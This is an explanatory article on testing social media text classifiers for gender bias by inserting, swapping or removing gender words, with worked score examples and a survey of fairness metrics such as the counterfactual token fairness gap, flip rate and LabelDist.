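# Inserting gender words into social media posts to test text classifiers

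## What a gender-word test is and why classifiers are tested this way

A gender-word test checks whether a program that labels texts responds to a stated gender. The tester adds or changes a word such as "woman" or "man" in a text and compares the program's output before and after. The programs tested this way include ones that sort social media posts, where a label can determine whether a post stays online or whether its author is offered help. Related tests change another single detail of a text, such as a name or a religion, and leave the rest unchanged.

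### Classifiers, scores and thresholds

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam. Programmers can write the rules by hand ("if the word 'love' appears, call the review positive"), but such rules break easily, so most developers let an algorithm learn from examples instead. The textbook chapter *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the usual method. People first label a collection of texts, called the training set. A learning algorithm then gives a weight to each feature of the texts, in the simplest case to each word, and adjusts the weights until the program's labels match the human ones as closely as possible. A positive weight counts as evidence for the category, and a negative weight counts as evidence against it.

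To classify a new text, the program adds the weights of its words to a fixed starting value. The total, z, is the log-odds of the category, or the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Here p is the probability that the text belongs to the category. Solving for p gives p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This number, between 0 and 1, is the classifier's score, which some authors call the confidence.

Suppose a classifier screens posts for signs of depression and is given the invented post "cried in the car again today, no idea why". Its starting value is −1.1, "cried" has a weight of 1.0, "again" has a weight of 0.4, and the other words have none. These add up to log-odds of 0.3, which convert to a score of 0.57. Neural network classifiers don't keep one fixed weight per word, because a word's effect depends on its neighbours, but they commonly convert log-odds to a score in the same way.

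To turn a score into a decision, somebody has to pick a threshold, the score above which the program applies the label. In an example from Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page of a course on machine learning, a spam filter scores one email at 0.51 and another at 0.99. With a threshold of 0.5 both go to the spam folder, and with a threshold of 0.95 only the second does. The obvious choice of 0.5 is often a bad one, because one kind of mistake may do more harm than the other or because the category may be rare. Clinicians who worry most about missing a depressed person would set the threshold low and accept more false alarms.

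Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do the same job without a training set of labelled posts. The user writes a prompt that describes the categories and asks for a label. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) had four such models judge whether statements were hateful and return a label, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a reason. The model writes this confidence as part of its answer, and its quality varies a good deal between models. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, one of the four, gave a confidence of 0.9 or more for 84% of its wrong answers. Small changes in such a number deserve less trust than changes in a score that a classifier computes from its weights.

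### What platforms and researchers use the scores for

The best-known use of classifiers on social media posts is moderation, the removal of abusive or otherwise forbidden material. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, plans to move more than 90% of its review work for some formats to its own language models by the end of 2026, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times. Some Meta staff told the Guardian that the systems miss nuance and take down posts that should stay up, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. Meta replies that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, is working on guidance for the whole industry, as its *Respecting Human Rights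 When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) explains.

Sentiment analysis sorts texts by whether the writer is favourable or unfavourable towards something. Firms can use it to follow what people post about a product, and political campaigns can do the same for a candidate.

Researchers also build classifiers that screen posts for illness, particularly depression. *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (2025) compares how differently neural networks and large language models treat demographic groups. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference* (2025) reports that conventional detectors tend to rely on information about the speaker's gender, although the detectors in that study used speech recordings, not posts.

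### How an identity word becomes a misleading cue

The algorithm sets the weights from patterns in the labelled texts. If a word appears mostly in texts with a certain label, the algorithm tends to give it a weight in favour of that label, even when the word has no bearing on whether the label is right. Researchers call such a misleading cue "spurious".

In a classic case, early versions of a classifier for toxic comments gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, a unit of Google, describe the classifier in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017). They defined toxic comments as rude or disrespectful ones likely to drive someone out of a discussion, and trained the classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors argue about articles. A likely reason for the high scores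 is that "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but in only 0.5% of all training comments. If toxic comments made up about 9.6% of the training set, as they did in a test set from the same source, then more than half of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58). An algorithm that learns from such data will treat the word as strong evidence of abuse. "Heterosexual" was slightly rarer in toxic comments than in comments overall.

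Dixon and colleagues then tested this explanation. They added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, enough that comments with "gay" and similar words would be toxic about as often as comments in general, and retrained the classifier. The false positive rate (the share of harmless texts that the classifier wrongly flags) had varied widely between identity words, and after retraining the sum of these differences was 29% smaller. Adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages did not help. This is good evidence that the make-up of the training data caused much of the problem, but most of the variation remained, so the word counts may not be the only cause.

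Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, found the same fault in their own toxicity classifier. It scored "Some people are gay" at 0.98 and "Some people are straight" at 0.02. With "Muslim" in the same position the score was 0.46, with "Jewish" 0.28 and with "Christian" 0.04. None of these sentences insults anyone. Such cases led Garg and colleagues to ask how a prediction would change if the text referred to a different group, which is also what a gender-word test measures. Jurafsky and Martin cite research in which widely used toxicity classifiers flagged harmless sentences that only mentioned women.

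These findings are old for the field, but the problem persists in newer classifiers. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, found that they frequently rely on identity words such as "black" to predict hate speech. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, ran several detectors, including Jigsaw's toxicity-scoring service Perspective, on texts about gay people. Perspective rightly flagged 87 of the texts as hateful and wrongly flagged 508; a typical false alarm began "Gay people are awesome". The second figure calls for caution because language models wrote the texts, and because the high number of false alarms did not appear when Becker and colleagues reran the analysis on the results of the earlier study they were replicating. They attributed the difference to the thresholds they had chosen, which shows how far a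 threshold can hide or expose a cue that is present in the scores either way. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day.

With large language models, the typical error seems to have shifted from false alarms to missed hate speech. Wang and Song filled a slot in each of 421 fixed sentences with seven different groups, so that only the identity word varied. False alarms on harmless sentences depended little on which group was named. But two of the four models missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. One of them, Hy4 Preview, treated "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike and the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of a model's accuracy on hateful and on harmless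 statements) above 0.95, and the gap cannot be inferred from that figure. The sentences were artificial, so the size of the gap on real posts is unknown.

### The reasoning of the test and two doubts about it

The post about crying in the car doesn't state the writer's gender. A tester can add one, making a version that begins "I am a woman" and another that begins "I am a man". Suppose the training posts labeled "depressed" mentioned women more often than the other posts did, so the invented classifier has a weight of 0.4 for "woman" and −0.4 for "man". The "woman" version then has a total of 0.7 and a score of 0.67, and the "man" version has a total of −0.1 and a score of 0.48. The original scored 0.57. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the "woman" version but not the "man" version, though the two are otherwise identical.

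If two posts differ only in the stated gender, and gender has no bearing on the correct label, a sound classifier should give both the same score. If the scores differ, the classifier is using gender as a misleading cue.

Something other than gender may have changed the score. "I am a woman" adds a gender, but it also adds three other words and a new sentence, and some classifiers react to almost any change of wording. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model changed its answers to medical exam questions 14.9% of the time after the patient's gender was swapped, and 14.1% of the time after a paraphrase alone.

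A classifier that passes the test may still be unfair to the men and women who post. The test compares two versions of one text, but men and women may also differ in their subjects and phrasing, so a classifier could ignore the word "woman" completely and still make more mistakes on posts by women. Garg and colleagues make a related point about texts that mention different groups. A classifier can treat both texts in every edited pair alike and still have unequal error rates across the groups, or have equal error rates and treat the paired texts differently. Fairness also depends on how a site uses the scores. Dixon and colleagues imagine a website that removes every comment above a threshold, where a classifier that scores comments containing the word "gay" too high would make it hard to discuss gay people. If the same site used the scores only to decide which comments a moderator reads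 first, comments with that word might appear sooner, which would put other commenters at a disadvantage.

### Why short posts are a special case

The post about crying in the car has nine words. Adding "I am a woman" brings it to thirteen, so the new sentence makes up 31% of the text. In a 500-word blog entry, it would make up less than 1%.

Short posts also tend to contain few other cues, so a gender word can move their scores further. A post with little evidence in either direction has a total near zero, where a small change in the total changes the score most. In the invented classifier, a weight of 0.4 raises the crying post's score from 0.57 to 0.67. A long post full of strong signs of depression might have a total of 4, and the same weight would raise its score only from 0.982 to 0.988.

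Some evidence from real comments indirectly supports the point about short posts. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019) took comments of at most 50 words from Reddit, Facebook and a fitness forum, replaced a pronoun in each with the name of a controversial celebrity, and measured how much a toxicity score changed. The score changed more in comments that originally scored lower (a correlation of −0.48), that is, in those with fewer signs of toxicity. The support is indirect because the experiment tested names and did not compare short comments with long ones.

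Many short posts, like the one about the car, also don't mention the writer's gender. Reddit users who do state it often use a shorthand such as "28F" for a 28-year-old woman, and a tester can change just the letter. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical triage by language models, changed "28F" to "28M" in this way. If a post has no such marker, the tester has to insert one, which changes the post more than a swap does because it adds a fact the writer left out.

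Editing a short post is less likely to produce nonsense than editing a long one. A long post may later mention a pregnancy or a beard that contradicts the gender inserted at the top. For a similar reason, Garg and colleagues measured the effect of their word swaps only on texts of at most ten tokens (words or pieces of words). But an added sentence makes a short post noticeably longer, and classifiers can use length as a cue. In the Wikipedia comments that Dixon and colleagues used, the toxic ones tended to be shorter, and their classifier was sensitive to length.

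## How the edited posts are made

One way to edit a post is to add a sentence such as "I am a woman". Edits differ in what they do to a gender marker (a word or phrase that states or implies someone's gender), whose gender they change and where the text comes from.

### Insertion, swap and removal

Insertion adds a gender marker to a post that has none, for instance by putting "I am a woman" in front of "cried in the car again today, no idea why". A swap replaces an existing marker with its opposite, so "My sister cried in the car again today, she has no idea why" becomes "My brother cried in the car again today, he has no idea why". The tester has to change both words, because a brother called "she" would confuse a reader and possibly the classifier. Removal deletes the marker or replaces it with a neutral word, as in "Someone in my family cried in the car again today, no idea why".

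Inserting a gender word into a post that had none lets the tester compare the edited post with the original and see whether "woman" raises the score, "man" lowers it, or both. A swap compares two stated genders and cannot separate these cases. The invented depression classifier, with weights of 0.4 for "woman" and −0.4 for "man", scored the crying post at 0.67 with "woman" and 0.48 with "man". A second classifier with a weight of 0.8 for "woman" and none for "man" would score them at 0.75 and 0.57. The swap changes the log-odds by 0.8 in both classifiers, and only a comparison with the unedited post, which scores 0.57, shows that "man" has no effect in the second.

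Removing a marker shows how much of a score depended on words that the writer chose to include. When every word has a fixed weight, removing a marker reverses the effect of inserting it. For example, removing "I am a woman" from the crying post lowers its score from 0.67 back to 0.57. In a neural network, a marker's effect can depend on the rest of the post. The posts used for removal also differ from those used for insertion, since people may mention their gender because it matters to their story.

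A post can still reveal gender after its gender words are removed. Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Implicit Gender Bias*, used a list of 66 terms to replace words such as "woman" and "man" with a neutral placeholder in replies to Facebook posts, and they masked the names of the people addressed. But one of their datasets held 184,000 replies to nine female tennis players and 29,000 to a single male player, so the word "tennis" alone suggested that a reply was addressed to a woman. Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, trained a program to recognise whether a Wikipedia page was about a man, a woman or neither. It was right for 89% of the pages about men and 88% of those about women. When they removed gendered words and names and trained it again, it was still right for 82% and 83%. If a classifier's score doesn't change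 after gender words are removed, that is therefore weak evidence that it ignores gender.

### The author, the addressee and the person mentioned

Dinan and colleagues distinguish the gender of the person speaking, the person spoken to and the person spoken about. In a social media post, these are the author, the addressee and anyone the post mentions. "I am a woman" indicates the author's gender, "ma'am" the addressee's, and "this woman" a third person's. To collect test sentences, they had crowd workers rewrite lines of dialogue until one of these genders was clear. A line about getting off work could become one about having coffee with "my friend and her dog", but not just "my friend", because "her" shows that the friend is a woman.

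Gender markers for one role were a poor guide to gender in another. A program trained only to recognise the author's gender was right for 78% of sentences rewritten to show it, but for only 47% of sentences rewritten to show the gender of a person mentioned, which is no better than chance.

The link between gender and offensiveness can reverse depending on the role. Dinan and colleagues ran a program that handled all three roles on dialogue labeled as safe or offensive. Among the lines to which it assigned a male or female author, 65% of the offensive ones had a male author, against 42% of the safe ones. But 71% of the offensive lines were about a man, against 81% of the safe ones. These figures are rough, because the program averaged only 67% accuracy on the rewritten sentences. If the pattern holds, a classifier trained on such data could learn to associate male authors with abuse and male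 subjects with its absence. A tester who swapped every "man" for "woman" regardless of role would mix the two effects and might detect neither.

Whose gender to edit depends on the classifier's job. The author's gender matters most for a depression screen, but for an abuse filter the gender of the person addressed or mentioned may matter as much. The addressee's gender is the hardest to edit, because "you" has no gender in English and a reply often contains no clue beyond an occasional "ma'am" or "bro".

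Some phrases can indicate the gender of both the person mentioned and the author. "My husband" refers to a man and leads many readers to assume the author is a woman. Changing it to "my wife" may lead readers to picture a male author, or a woman married to a woman.

### Sentences written for the test

The easiest texts to edit are those the tester writes for the purpose. A template is a fixed sentence with a slot for a gender marker, such as "This ___ feels angry". *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) presents the Equity Evaluation Corpus, a well-known collection built from eleven templates. Seven combine a person with an emotion word, as in "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking", and four are neutral, as in "I saw my sister in the market". The slot holds a phrase from one of ten pairs, such as "my sister" and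 "my brother", or one of forty first names. Filling every slot in every way gives 8,640 sentences.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested the corpus on 219 systems that fifty teams had entered in a competition to rate the emotion in tweets on a scale from 0 to 1. The teams ran their systems on the sentences without knowing what the sentences were for. Kiritchenko and Mohammad then compared 1,584 pairs of scores for each system. Depending on the emotion, about 75% to 86% of the systems consistently scored sentences about one gender higher. For anger, 21 of 46 systems gave higher scores to the sentences about women and 13 to those about men. For fear, 12 gave higher scores to the sentences about women and 23 to those about men. Among the systems with a consistent difference, the average gap was at most 0.03, but the gap for a single pair reached 0.34. The average gap tended to be larger for neutral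 sentences, as expected, since they contain few other cues.

Templates give the tester full control, because the two sentences in a pair differ only in the marker. But the sentences don't read like real posts. The 8,640 sentences contain only 135 different words and average about seven words each. The gender word also always refers to a person mentioned in the sentence, while the competition asked for the emotion of the person tweeting. "My daughter feels devastated" describes the daughter's emotion and reveals little about the parent's, so the corpus can't be used to test how a system treats male and female authors. Slightly rewording a template without changing its meaning can also change the results considerably.

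### Real posts and word lists

Real posts avoid this artificiality. The simplest way to swap the gender words in them is to run a program that replaces each word using a list of pairs. This fails for some English pronouns. In "I told her that her keys were on the table", the first "her" should become "him" and the second "his". In the other direction, "his" becomes "her" in "his keys" but "hers" in "the keys are his". The program has to work out the grammar of each sentence before it can choose. Kiritchenko and Mohammad avoided this problem because they knew the grammatical role of every slot in advance.

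Swapping nouns causes subtler problems. *Towards Fairer NLP Models* (Sobhani and Delany, 2024) lists paired terms, including "wizard" and "witch", "lord" and "lady", and "god" and "goddess". The list was compiled to detect gender, and using it for swaps would often change a post's meaning or make it sound unnatural. "She's a witch" is usually an insult, while "he's a wizard" is usually praise. "The lady next door" would become "the lord next door", and "oh my god" would become "oh my goddess". Social media posts also use "man" as an exclamation that doesn't indicate anyone's gender, as in "man, cried in the car again today".

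Some posts stop making sense when the gender word is swapped. If "28F, seven months pregnant" becomes "28M, seven months pregnant", the classifier's score may change only because the post is now absurd. Other swaps produce sensible posts that deserve a different label from the original, so the two scores should differ.

Sobhani and Delany leave the posts unedited and instead search a dataset for texts about men and texts about women, so that a tester can compare a classifier's performance on the two sets. The simpler version of their method, Identity Term Sampling, counts the male and female terms in a text and labels it with the gender that has more. The other, Identity Term Pattern Extraction, parses each sentence and looks for gender terms in nine grammatical patterns, in a fixed order that starts with the subject. In a sentence about a "pioneering female CEO" who faced criticism from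 "some men", it finds the CEO first and labels the sentence female.

On datasets with known genders, both versions were right for more than 99% of the biographies they labelled, but they were less accurate on online comments, the material closest to social media posts. The counting version was right for 97% of the comments it labelled as about women but only 81% of those it labelled as about men. The pattern version was right for 94% and 72%, respectively. Generic uses of male words may account for some of these errors.

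This method yields natural text, but the posts about women and the posts about men also differ in other ways, so comparing the two sets does not isolate the effect of the gender word. It also leaves out most posts: in a sentiment dataset of two million texts, the pattern version could assign a gender to only about one in ten. The method can also reveal misleading cues that a classifier could pick up. In a set of 17,000 tweets, it labelled 25% of the offensive tweets as about women, against 12% of the inoffensive ones. A tester can then swap the gender words in just the posts that contain a gender, and Sobhani and Delany do the same with training data.

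### Letting a language model make the edit

A language model can take the grammar into account. Qian, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP*, collected about 100,000 pairs of texts in which a person had rewritten the first text to change someone's gender, race or age. They then trained a model on these pairs. Given a text, one word in it and a target such as "man", the model changes that word and every other reference to the same person. In one example, a woman sits brushing her hair and a boy climbs up beside her. With the target "non-binary", the model changes the woman to "they" throughout and leaves the boy as "he", whereas a word list would have changed him too. Qian and colleagues left words such as "doctor" and "pink" alone, because their link to a gender is only a stereotype.

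Changing the gender words in a text can make it factually wrong. For example, a passage about Queen Victoria became one about King Victor, an unmarried young man whose future husband is Albert. This happens less often with ordinary posts, but any details that fit only one gender stay in the edited version.

General-purpose models need no such training. *BTC-SAM* (Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues, 2025) uses two of them, ChatGPT-3.5 and LLaMA-3-8B, to write test sentences for sentiment classifiers from scratch. The user supplies a type of bias and the groups to compare, such as "he" and "she". The model lists ideas stereotypically associated with each group ("leader" for "he", "homemaker" for "she") and writes sentences around them. It then rewrites every sentence for the other group, with instructions to change nothing else, and produces further versions with different wording or sentence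 structure.

The edited posts are longer and more varied than templates, with about 22 words per sentence and about 5,700 different words. They were only slightly better at exposing gender bias. Across 14 sentiment classifiers, the scores within a pair differed by more than 0.2 in 5.8% of the trials, against 4.7% for the Equity Evaluation Corpus. The figure was 13.4% for CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs written by crowd workers, but this does not make it the best of the three, because some of its pairs are flawed and the score gaps in those pairs may have nothing to do with bias.

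Many generated pairs were unusable. The pipeline threw out 1,279 test cases, or 17.6%, and two of the researchers removed another 635 by hand. In some cases the model had written a sentence with no gender in it, such as one about a confident CEO, so the "male" and "female" versions were identical. In others it added its own stereotypes. When Kardkovács and colleagues asked for a white version of a sentence about Latino friends, the group went to "the American club" but still spent the night salsa dancing. The generated sentences also don't read like tweets. Between 78% and 93% of those in the first drafts were positive, and a typical one praises a woman for "her unwavering loyalty to her social circle". Having the model edit real posts, then comparing the versions word by word, avoids much of this.

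If the classifier is itself a language model, the tester can also leave the post unchanged and put the marker in the prompt, for example "The author of this post is a woman". This works for any post and avoids grammatical problems. But the model may respond more or less strongly to a statement in the prompt than to the same fact in the author's own words. The result also has little relevance for a platform that never tells its classifier who wrote a post.

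### Names and sex-linked content

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested how five language models rank emergency patients by urgency, from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5. The case descriptions came from the records of a Boston hospital, and each opened with a line giving the patient's name, age and gender. The design deals with two problems that also arise with social media posts.

Some texts are unsuitable for swapping because their content fits only one sex. Young and Matthews excluded 4,577 obstetric visits from the records, then sampled 9,368 cases. In 22 of these, the complaint still concerned pregnancy or an organ such as the ovaries or the prostate. They used these cases to measure accuracy but made no swapped versions of them, which left 9,346 pairs.

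The other problem is that a first name can suggest race and age as well as gender. The Equity Evaluation Corpus contains "Latoya" and "Adam", and swapping them would change race along with gender. To many American readers, "Nancy" also sounds older than "Courtney". The hospital records contained no names, so Young and Matthews drew first names from pools matched to each patient's gender and race. In their main test, they changed the gender word and replaced the name with one from the same racial pool. They kept the stated age the same, which limits how much a name can suggest a different age. Most posts don't give an age, so a name can be more misleading about it.

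Young and Matthews ran extra conditions on two of the models to find out whether the models reacted to the gender word or the name. The gender-only swap changed "Keisha, 59-year-old female" to "Keisha, 59-year-old male". The name-only swap changed Keisha to Aaliyah, another name from the pool for Black women, and left the gender alone.

| Edit (DeepSeek-V3.1) | Cases in which the urgency level changed | Changes against the female version for each change against the male version |
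|---|---|---|
| Gender word only | 11.0% | 1.57 |
| Name only, same gender | 9.9% | 1.02 |
| Gender word and name | 12.0% | 2.15 |

Changing the name changed DeepSeek's answer almost as often as changing the gender did, but without favouring either sex. Changing the gender word produced a lean against women, which was stronger when the name changed too. The other model, Gemini-3-Flash, showed no lean when only the gender changed and a ratio of 1.34 when both changed. This result is harder to interpret because Young and Matthews ran Gemini's extra conditions through a different online service from the main test. Its answers changed in 18% to 19% of cases in all the extra conditions, compared with 11.7% in the main test, and the change of service may explain part of the difference.

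Each single swap has a limitation. Changing only the gender word can produce an unusual combination, such as "Keisha, 59-year-old male", and a model may react to the mismatch. Changing only the name, from one woman's to another's, cannot show the effect of replacing a woman's name with a man's. Testing that would take another condition, with a man's name and no gender word.

### Stated and hinted gender

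Names fall between stating a person's gender and hinting at it. In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) separate words whose meaning includes gender, such as "woman" and "sister", from words linked to gender by stereotype, such as "nurse". They put names in the first group but acknowledge that a gender guessed from a name can be wrong. In two language models, they found that the parts of the network responsible for the two kinds of gender overlapped heavily. A classifier built on such a model might therefore react to hints of gender that no word list contains.

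Testers can insert hints as well as explicit statements. In *Can AI Relate*, Gabriel, Puri and colleagues (2024) started with eleven Reddit posts asking for mental health advice, chosen because the language model GPT-4 could not guess anything about who wrote them. They edited each post to make the writer a Black or white man or woman, both explicitly ("I am a 32yo Black woman") and implicitly ("Being a 32yo girls girl wearing my natural hair"). This gave eight kinds of edit, with the unedited posts as controls. GPT-4 and paid crowd workers then replied to the posts, and a set of classifiers scored the empathy in the replies, so the experiment did not test how classifiers label the posts themselves.

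The overall empathy of GPT-4's replies hardly varied, averaging between 0.47 and 0.55 across the eight edits, on a scale from 0 to 2, against 0.53 for the unedited posts. The human replies varied more, and for some authors they differed by whether the post hinted at the author's identity or stated it. On the part of the scale that measures emotional warmth, replies to white men averaged 1.11 when the post hinted at their identity and 0.63 when it stated it. For white women the averages were almost equal, at 0.88 and 0.90. With eleven posts and at most ten human replies to each version, differences of this size could easily be chance.

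The edits also show how hard it is to hint at gender alone. Each one signals gender, race and age together, so comparing an edited post with the original cannot show which of them mattered. Isolating gender requires comparing, say, the Black woman's version with the Black man's, and even then the hints add other content. "Natural hair" introduces a topic, and "girls girl" describes an attitude towards other women.

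Whether a post counts as neutral depends on who judges it. Gabriel and colleagues compared GPT-4's guesses about 100 posts with those of a human checker, and the two agreed on the author's gender in 81% of cases. Most disagreements about gender arose because GPT-4 made a guess where the human declined to. A model may therefore already infer a gender from a post that looks neutral to the tester, and inserting "I am a woman" would then confirm or contradict that inference.

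### Markers beyond "man" and "woman"

Most of these methods use only two genders. The Equity Evaluation Corpus has only male and female phrases, although Kiritchenko and Mohammad planned to add others, and Sobhani and Delany's list pairs male terms with female ones. Dinan and colleagues criticise word lists for this limitation. Their training data has a neutral category that includes non-binary people, but their rewritten sentences cover only men and women.

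In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) studied the text that language models generate. They took 200 opening phrases, half beginning with "he" and half with "she", and removed other references to gender, occupation and place. They then wrote each phrase with eleven sets of pronouns ("he", "she", "they" and eight newer sets such as "xe" and "ze"), which gave 2,200 prompts.

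The same substitution would work on posts that mention someone, but with two complications. "They cried in the car again today" may refer to one person or several, so the edit can change the number of people as well as the gender. Newer pronouns such as "xe" are rare, so a classifier may shift its score because the word seldom appeared in its training data. Pronouns are of little use for indicating the author's gender, because people write about themselves as "I". The tester instead has to insert a statement such as "I am non-binary". This has no single opposite, so the natural comparisons are with "I am a woman", "I am a man" and the unedited post.

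## How the change in the score is measured

Editing a post gives the tester two scores to compare. A test covers hundreds or thousands of posts, so the tester has to summarize the differences between scores in a few numbers. Researchers do this in several ways, and a classifier can look biased by one measure and neutral by another.

In an invented example, a depression classifier scores two versions of each of three posts, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman". The classifier is a neural network, so the effect of the gender word on the score can depend on the rest of the post.

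| Invented post | Score, "man" | Score, "woman" | Shift in score | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "skipped lunch again, couldn't face people" | 0.45 | 0.55 | +0.10 | +0.40 |
| "haven't slept in days, what's the point" | 0.95 | 0.966 | +0.016 | +0.40 |
| "gym at 5am or I feel useless all day" | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.44 |

### Signed and absolute averages

To find the mean signed shift, the tester subtracts one score from the other in every pair, always in the same order, and averages the results. If f(x) is the score of text x, then

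mean signed shift = average of [f("woman" version) − f("man" version)].

The mean change for the three posts is (0.10 + 0.016 − 0.10) / 3, or about 0.005. Its sign shows which gender tends to score higher. It is close to zero because the 0.10 rise for the lunch post and the 0.10 fall for the gym post cancel out. A classifier that treated skipped meals as a warning sign in women and hard exercise as one in men could pass a test that reported only this mean.

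Taking the absolute value of each difference before averaging prevents this. The mean absolute shift of the three posts is (0.10 + 0.016 + 0.10) / 3, or 0.072. Garg and colleagues call their version the counterfactual token fairness gap. For a single text x it is

gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)|,

where x′ stands for each version of x with one identity word replaced by another. The gap for a whole dataset is the average over its texts.

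Garg and colleagues' toxicity classifier had a gap of 0.140 on harmless forum comments and 0.241 on toxic ones. They reported the two separately because changing the group named in an insult can change whether the comment is toxic, in which case the scores should differ. The gap also depends on the list of words, and with a second set of identity words the same classifier's gap on harmless comments was 0.091. An average can also hide extreme pairs, like this classifier's scores for the sentences about gay and straight people. Their definition of a fair classifier is stricter than requiring a small average, because the difference in every pair must stay below a fixed limit.

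When shifts are averaged as absolute values, random changes add up instead of cancelling. Suppose gender doesn't affect a classifier's scores, but incidental differences in wording move each score at random with a standard deviation of 0.03. Two random values from the same normal distribution differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, so the mean absolute shift would be about 0.034. Over 1,000 posts, the mean signed shift would usually be within 0.003 of zero. A mean absolute shift is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much a control edit unrelated to gender moves the same scores.

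### Spread and range over many substitutions

A tester who substitutes more than two words or names gets a set of scores for each post. Prabhakaran and colleagues introduced measures for this case in their experiment with celebrity names. They drew 1,000 comments from each of four sources (politicians' Facebook pages, those of other public figures, Reddit and the fitness forum Fitocracy), balanced male and female pronouns, and scored sentiment from −1 to 1 and toxicity from 0 to 1.

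If x is a comment and xₙ is the same comment with name n in place of the pronoun, their three measures of the score are:

- ScoreSens (for one name) = average over comments of [f(xₙ) − f(x)]
- ScoreDev = average over comments of the standard deviation of f(xₙ) across the names
- ScoreRange = average over comments of [highest f(xₙ) − lowest f(xₙ)]

ScoreSens is the average signed change from the original comment's score. On the Reddit comments, some names raised the toxicity score by more than 0.03 on average, and others lowered it by almost 0.02. ScoreDev and ScoreRange measure how much the choice of name affects the score overall, but not which names raise it.

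For toxicity, the range was between 0.10 and 0.12 in all four sources, and the standard deviation was about 0.02. For sentiment, the range was between 0.36 and 0.42. The sentiment scale is twice as wide, but half the sentiment range is still well above the toxicity range. Some of this variation is legitimate. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that "he is like Hitler" and "he is like Gandhi" should get very different sentiment scores, because famous names carry meaning.

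The range also depends on the number of versions. Adding a version can widen the range but never narrow it, so a longer list of names tends to produce a larger range even if the differences in score are only noise. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) calculated in *AgentFairBench* that, for normally distributed noise, the average range is 1.5 times the average difference between two versions when there are three versions, 2.25 times when there are six and 2.73 times when there are ten. In an earlier draft, they had compared a range over six groups with the difference between two runs of the same input and reported the ratio of about 2.4 as a substantial disparity, although noise alone would produce a ratio of about 2.25.

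A test with "man", "woman" and "non-binary" versions would show a range about 50% larger than a test with two versions, from noise alone. For the same reason, Prabhakaran and colleagues' range of 0.10 for a list of names is not comparable to a gap of 0.10 between "man" and "woman". With only two versions, the range is the absolute difference between the scores and the standard deviation is a fixed fraction of it, so ScoreRange and ScoreDev add nothing to the mean absolute shift.

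Papers sometimes use the same name for different measures. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, use "mean absolute score difference" for the average difference over all pairs of versions. Morla and colleagues use it for the range over six versions.

### Changes of label

Whether a shift matters to the person who wrote the post often depends on whether the label changes. The flip rate counts such changes:

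flip rate = (number of pairs whose two versions get different labels) / (number of pairs).

With a threshold of 0.5, only the lunch post flips, so the flip rate is one in three. The rate doesn't show which gender the classifier flags, and it can change with the threshold. At a threshold of 0.35, it is still one in three, but the gym post flips instead, and the classifier flags the man rather than the woman. At a threshold of 0.6, no post flips. A flip rate is more useful when reported with counts in each direction, like those Young and Matthews reported for emergency patients, and with results for several thresholds.

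Most posts on a platform are nowhere near the threshold, and they dilute the flip rate. Suppose the tester adds 97 posts about football and recipes that score about 0.05 in both versions. The flip rate falls from 33% to 1%, although the classifier treats the original three posts exactly as before. Prabhakaran and colleagues' fourth measure, LabelDist, leaves out the posts that the classifier never flags. It is a Jaccard distance, which compares two sets:

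LabelDist = 1 − (texts flagged in both versions) / (texts flagged in at least one version).

At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the sleep post in both versions and the lunch post only in the "woman" version, so the distance is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, with or without the 97 extra posts. In the experiment with names, LabelDist (averaged over the names) was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. This means that, on average, 10% to 40% of the comments flagged in at least one version lost or gained the label when a name replaced a pronoun. Prabhakaran and colleagues describe this as roughly 10% to 40% of the comments labelled toxic. The distance was high even at high thresholds, where a classifier flags few comments and each changed label has a larger effect on the distance.

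Flip rates also grow with the number of versions if the tester counts a text as flipped whenever any two of its versions get different labels. Wang and Song found that changing the group named in a hateful sentence changed the label in 10.5% of their sentences for one model and in 0.9% for another. Each sentence had seven versions, so these figures are not comparable to flip rates for a single swap of "man" and "woman". Morla and colleagues calculated the effect for a system that flags each version at random 10% of the time. Two versions then get different labels in 18% of cases, and six versions do not all get the same label in 47%.

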